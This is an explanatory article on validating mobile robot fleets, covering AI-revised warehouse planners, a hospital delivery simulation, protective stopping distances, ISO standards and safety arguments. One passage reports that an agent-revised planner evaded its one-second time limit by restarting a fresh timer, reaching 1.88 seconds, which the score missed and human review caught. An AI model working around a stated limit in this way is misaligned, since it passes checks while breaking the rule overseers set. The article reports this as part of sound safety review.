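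The simulated floor is modeled on an existing warehouse and has 100 robots, 691 free cells and many aisles only one cell wide. The agents raised the number of completed tasks by 22% to 60%. Several of them independently discovered the narrow-corridor problem described earlier and solved it by giving priority to a robot leaving an aisle, so that it pushes back the robot trying to enter.

A separate program, the validator, checks every simulated move. It rejects a plan if two robots would occupy the same cell or swap cells. The researchers confirmed that none of the 102 changes that set a new best score had altered the validator, so a bad change could slow the robots but not make them collide in the simulation.

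This is a good design, but its guarantee holds only on the grid. The validator allows a robot to enter a cell that another is just leaving, which is a collision under the rules of Müller's grid. If the robot in front stalls on a real floor, the one behind needs another way to stop.

Human review also found faults that the score did not reflect. One revised planner could take up to 1.88 seconds, although the rule allowed one, because it could spend 0.88 seconds on trial calculations before starting its main search with a fresh one-second limit. The overrun had no drawback in simulation, but physical robots need a safe response when a plan arrives late. The researchers had not yet run any of the revised planners on physical robots.

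### Hospital deliveries depend on the building

In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated deliveries using 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. They used fixed rules to assign each job to a person or a robot. Besides the robots' journeys, the model included the staff time needed to load, receive and clean the robots, and queues for lifts and chargers.

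Adding two robots made service slightly worse, raising the share of late or incomplete requests by 0.37 percentage points and the share of urgent ones by 0.82. Staff spent 56.4 minutes per 100 beds per day supporting the robots. Such results depend strongly on the building. In one later scenario without robots, doubling the assumed lift capacity cut late requests from 55.11% to 3.18%.

The staffing, deadlines and types of delivery were assumptions, because the Freiburg data did not include them. The model also leaves out obstacle avoidance, errors in the robots' estimated positions and encounters with pedestrians. It can therefore test whether robots would arrive on time, but not whether they would pass a patient safely.

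Siwek and Świetlicka mention pilots of a logistics robot in three European hospitals and a six-month comparison of manual and robot delivery in one centre. They caution that results from one hospital do not apply directly to another unless the workflow and resources are comparable. The same caution applies to safety, because six months of operation in wide corridors does not show that a robot can safely share a narrow one.

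### How working robots stop

Engineers usually protect people with equipment that works independently of the navigation software. A safety-rated laser scanner measures distances in a horizontal plane near the floor and triggers a protective stop if something enters a preset area called the protective field. The stop brakes the robot regardless of the policy's output. Many robots also have a larger warning field that makes them slow down first.

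The field has to be at least as long as the distance the robot needs to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a + m.

Here v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the deceleration and m is a margin for measurement error. With v = 1 metre per second, t = 0.2 seconds, a = 1 metre per second squared and m = 0.1 metres, the field must be 0.8 metres long. At half that speed, it needs to be only about 0.33 metres long. Speed limits are therefore especially useful in narrow places, where a long field would keep detecting walls and shelves.

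This calculation assumes the obstacle stands still. If two such robots meet head-on in the corridor, each detects the other at 0.8 metres, but together they need 1.4 metres to stop. They collide while each is still moving at about 0.77 metres per second. A person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers another 1.2 metres while it stops. To avoid hitting another robot or a person, the robot needs a longer detection field, a lower speed or a traffic system that keeps them apart.

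A scanner also misses objects above or below its plane, such as an overhanging tabletop. If operators cannot make shared space safe enough, they can fence off the robots' area.

The physical robots in Abdalwhab and colleagues' factory trial each carried two safety-rated scanners, whose readings went into the learned policy. Scanners used this way give the policy information about the robot's surroundings but do not by themselves provide a protective stop. Protection that does not depend on learning requires a connection from the scanners to the brakes that bypasses the policy.

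### What the standards ask for

ISO 3691-4 is the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include many warehouse robots. It requires the system that detects people to reach performance level d, a reliability grade from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. At this level, the safety function may fail dangerously, on average, once every one million to ten million hours of operation.

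By the rule of three used earlier for the Robotarium trials, showing through test driving that the failure rate is below one in a million per hour would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from component failure rates, the use of duplicate circuits and the share of faults the system detects itself. A neural network has no comparable failure rates for its parts, which is one reason to keep it out of the stopping function.

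The standard calls for physical tests of whether the protective field is long enough, because the reliability figure does not show this. The tests use objects that stand in for parts of a person. One is a cylinder 20 centimetres across and 60 centimetres long that lies in the truck's path, and another is an upright cylinder 7 centimetres across and 40 centimetres tall. The cylinders do not move, so passing the test does not show what happens when a person walks into the truck's path. Simulation can help engineers choose the field and find difficult cases, but a simulated stop does not replace a test of the actual truck.

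ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that work near people. It requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of the robot's intended use and then verify the protective measures, using methods such as inspection, measurement and practical tests. Simulation can inform the risk assessment, but good safety results in simulation do not replace checks on the physical robot. A separate standard, ISO 10218, covers industrial robot arms.

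### What injury records leave out

A useful injury rate for a fleet of mobile robots requires the number of contacts with people, the severity of each contact, and the hours that robots spent near people. Public records seldom contain all of this. In the United States, many employers send the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, yearly totals of injuries and hours worked at each site. These totals do not separate injuries caused by robots from falls or strained backs, and they do not include robot-hours.

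Sites with and without robots may also differ in age, workload and type of goods, so comparing their injury rates does not isolate the effect of the robots. Robots can also change injury rates without touching anyone. If they bring shelves to workers faster, for example, they may reduce walking but increase repetitive lifting. A safety filter that prevents every collision would have no effect on injuries from that lifting.

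Fleets could still provide far stronger evidence than laboratories. If 200 robots each worked 4,000 hours among people in a year and injured no one, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate would be about 3.75 per million robot-hours, assuming the hours are independent. A fleet of a million robots would accumulate the same 800,000 robot-hours in 48 minutes. But the bound would apply to the whole system, including its scanners, speed limits and fences.

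Operators can learn sooner from events that are less serious but more common than injuries. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging near misses, late interventions and tasks that a robot completed unsafely. In the corridor, a sudden rise in protective stops after a software update would be a reason to investigate before anyone is hurt. The number of stops does not measure injury risk, though, because a longer protective field produces more stops and may make the robot safer.

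### A safety argument for the corridor

The review by Kim and colleagues concerns robots that handle objects, but its main proposal also suits teams of mobile robots. They want developers to provide evidence of safety as well as performance when they transfer a system from simulation to hardware. After the transfer, a robot may still complete its task but exceed a force limit, lose the margin it needs to recover, or intervene too late. Developers should therefore state in their safety argument which assumptions came from the simulator and what evidence supports them on the physical robot.

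Kim and colleagues also distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical evidence, and observed results without a statistical guarantee. The table applies these ideas to the narrow corridor, which is now in a hospital and shared with people.

| Claim | What a simulator or formal model can support | Evidence needed from the site |
|---|---|---|
| The give-way rule never lets both robots enter the narrow part | A check of every case in a finite model | Logs of positions, delays and lost messages that stay within the model's limits |
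| One policy deadlocks less often than another | A comparison over thousands of identical encounters | A smaller trial with the physical robots |
| A robot stops before it reaches a person | A search for the worst combinations of speed, load and delay | Stopping tests with real loads, brakes and floors |
| People rarely step in front of a robot | No direct support | Observations at different times of day |
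| Contacts stay below a stated rate | An estimate based on the other claims | Contacts, near misses and robot-hours after deployment |

The last claim shows how the two kinds of evidence fit together. Suppose observers count 300 encounters a day between robots and people, and in 1% of them a person steps into a robot's path. In the simulator, the robot fails to stop in time in 0.2% of such cases. The expected number of contacts is

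300 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.006 per day,

or one every 167 days. Only the last of the three factors comes from the simulator.

That factor is also the one the reality gap affects. In He and colleagues' single-robot trial, collisions were almost five times as common on hardware as in simulation. A fivefold increase here would mean a contact about every 33 days. The hospital cannot assume the same ratio, because it came from a different robot and task. Its engineers would need to test their own robot with a dummy.

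If the robot stops in time in all 50 dummy tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 5.8%. At that rate, the estimate would be one contact every six days. To support the simulator's figure of 0.2% with physical tests alone, the engineers would need about 1,500 tests without a failure. This is a strong argument for an independent protective stop, because engineers can assess its reliability without testing the policy in every situation it might encounter.

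The argument should also specify when changes require new validation. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this for changes to the robot, its sensors, its training data or its policy. For a fleet, it should also cover changes in the building and the work. In *Late Autumn*, the revised planners kept much of their advantage on another layout, but lost most of it when 80% of the tasks were outbound. Two of the six planners then completed 6% fewer tasks than the original. A busy season could similarly change the mix of tasks in a real warehouse, with more robots meeting in places that were quiet during the safety trial.

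### Situations that nobody can stage

Some of the most important tests would be unethical to run with real people. Researchers cannot ask a patient to fall in front of a loaded robot, or a child to run out from behind a bed while the robot's brakes are failing. Waiting for such events to happen in a working hospital would be worse. A simulator can produce these events on demand and repeat them with a slightly faster robot, a later warning or a wetter floor.

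Simulation also lets engineers test combinations of conditions. Five positions for the person, four robot speeds, three floor surfaces, three loads and five communication delays give 900 cases. Running each case 20 times takes 18,000 trials. Engineers can run them all in a simulator, then repeat the worst few cases on hardware with a dummy.

Kim and colleagues cite self-driving cars, whose developers use simulators to test rare events before deployment. They recommend combining simulated hazards with records of real failures. In the corridor, an operator could take a logged near miss, rebuild it in the simulator and vary the timing until the robots collide. If the simulator cannot reproduce the original near miss, it probably lacks something that matters, such as a delay or a patch of slippery floor. The operator should find out what is missing before using the simulator to approve the next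 policy.
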